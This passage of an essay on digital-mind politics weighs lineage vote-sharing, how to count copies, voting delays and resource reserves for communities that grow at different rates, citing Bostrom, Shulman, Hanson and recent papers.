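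Illegal copies are the hardest case for equality. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But they also say there could be overriding practical reasons to give illegally mass-produced copies less political power. Giving these copies full votes would reward whoever made them, but the copies did not choose to break the law. Another participant in the discussion suggested transferring the maker's property and rights to the illegal copy. This would deter people from making one copy, but if someone made a hundred, each might receive a hundredth of a vote and too little property to live on.

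### Votes and resources for each lineage

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share her voting power with them. Her lineage, meaning the original mind and all the copies that descend from it, would then gain no voting power by growing. If every founding member of the two communities started with one vote, each community would still have 1,000 votes after a year. A member of the software business would have 1/4,096 of a vote, and a member of the order half a vote.

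This removes the reward for manufacturing voters, but it also penalises people for their ancestry. A copy might live apart from her relatives for fifty years and disagree with all of them, yet have only a tiny fraction of a vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes the objection with an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She has no say in the laws and economic arrangements she lives under, and her makers do not let her form political views, for fear of annoying customers. Someone with one four-thousandth of a vote could make nearly the same complaint.

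Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give some support to different treatment. They reject extending human rights to artificial persons on identical terms, because such persons would differ from us in their identity over time, what they need to continue existing, and their reasons for cooperating. They infer that artificial persons would have different kinds of claims, but do not infer that these would be weaker. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* goes further and suggests that the whole vocabulary of human rights will probably not survive the arrival of very advanced AI.

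The top layer would need a register of every mind's descent, and would have to decide how much a copy must change before it founds a new lineage. If small changes were enough, a ruler could edit each copy slightly and claim a full vote for it. But a rule that discounted even large changes could keep someone with an entirely different character in the lineage of an ancestor she had never met. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains why there may be no obvious answer, asking whether seventeen instances of the AI model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and whether to count by model, by instance or by shared goals.

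*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) ran the same copying process under three sets of economic rules. When copies counted as full participants, the process ended with 40 participants. When they counted as temporary workers without accounts, it ended with 24 participants and 64 workers. The third set of rules also produced 40 participants, but 16 of them were successors who shared duties with the rest of their lineage. The same tasks finished at the same times in every case, so the number of participants depended on the rules. An official who chose the rules for a register of lineages would therefore also be choosing who had power.

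One alternative from the LessWrong discussion was to make copies wait before they could vote, as children do, so that nobody could multiply just before an election. But a copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience eighteen years in less than a week, and its makers could design it not to change its opinions. Hanson was more optimistic about representation, and thought a large copy family could easily find someone to speak for it in a legislature.

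Sharing votes within a lineage would not restore the threat of leaving, because the ruler who replaced his departing resident with a new copy would still net 9 from it, whether or not it could vote. Sharing a fixed entitlement to computers might restrain him more, because another copy would bring the lineage no extra hardware. But as the lineage grew, each member's share could soon become too small to keep it running.

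### Territory for slow-growing communities

The global authority could instead reserve land, energy and computers for each community, which a fast-growing neighbour could not take by buying them or by outvoting others. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of accessible resources, for example 10 per cent, though they do not propose reserves for particular communities. They also warn that most future resources lie in outer space, where current property arrangements offer no stable framework. A society that reached those resources first could grow until the others were powerless in any conflict.

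Reserves would let communities grow at different rates without requiring officials to approve every copy. But the top layer would need control over all unclaimed resources, including those in space, and would have to defend the boundaries against the wishes of almost everyone alive. If the order and the business each had half the available energy, after a year a member of the order would have 2,048 times as much as a member of the business. The business's founders chose to grow that fast, but most of its members did not exist at the time.

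Shulman and Bostrom compare a protected human minority to other minorities that societies support at some expense, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also warn that people have used similar arguments for special privileges to justify oppression, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The comparison with the elderly is strongest if the reserve meets a need, and weaker if members of the order have far more than they can use while neighbouring copies cannot afford to keep running.

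Hanson's 1994 essay recommended integrating emulations into society as fully as possible, and advised against banishing them to space or the seas. He argued that short people do not rise up against tall people because the two groups live and work together, and that violence is more common between groups separated by geography and culture. An archipelago with permanent reserves would keep groups apart, so it would depend more heavily on the top layer to keep the peace.

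The reserve would also have to decide whom to admit. If only 1 per cent of the business's members wanted to join, the order, a community of 2,000, would have 40,960 applicants. It could lose control of its way of life within a day if it admitted them all, and those it turned away would need somewhere else to go. The top layer could set aside territory for them too, but every community would then have a reason to make more people than it could support.
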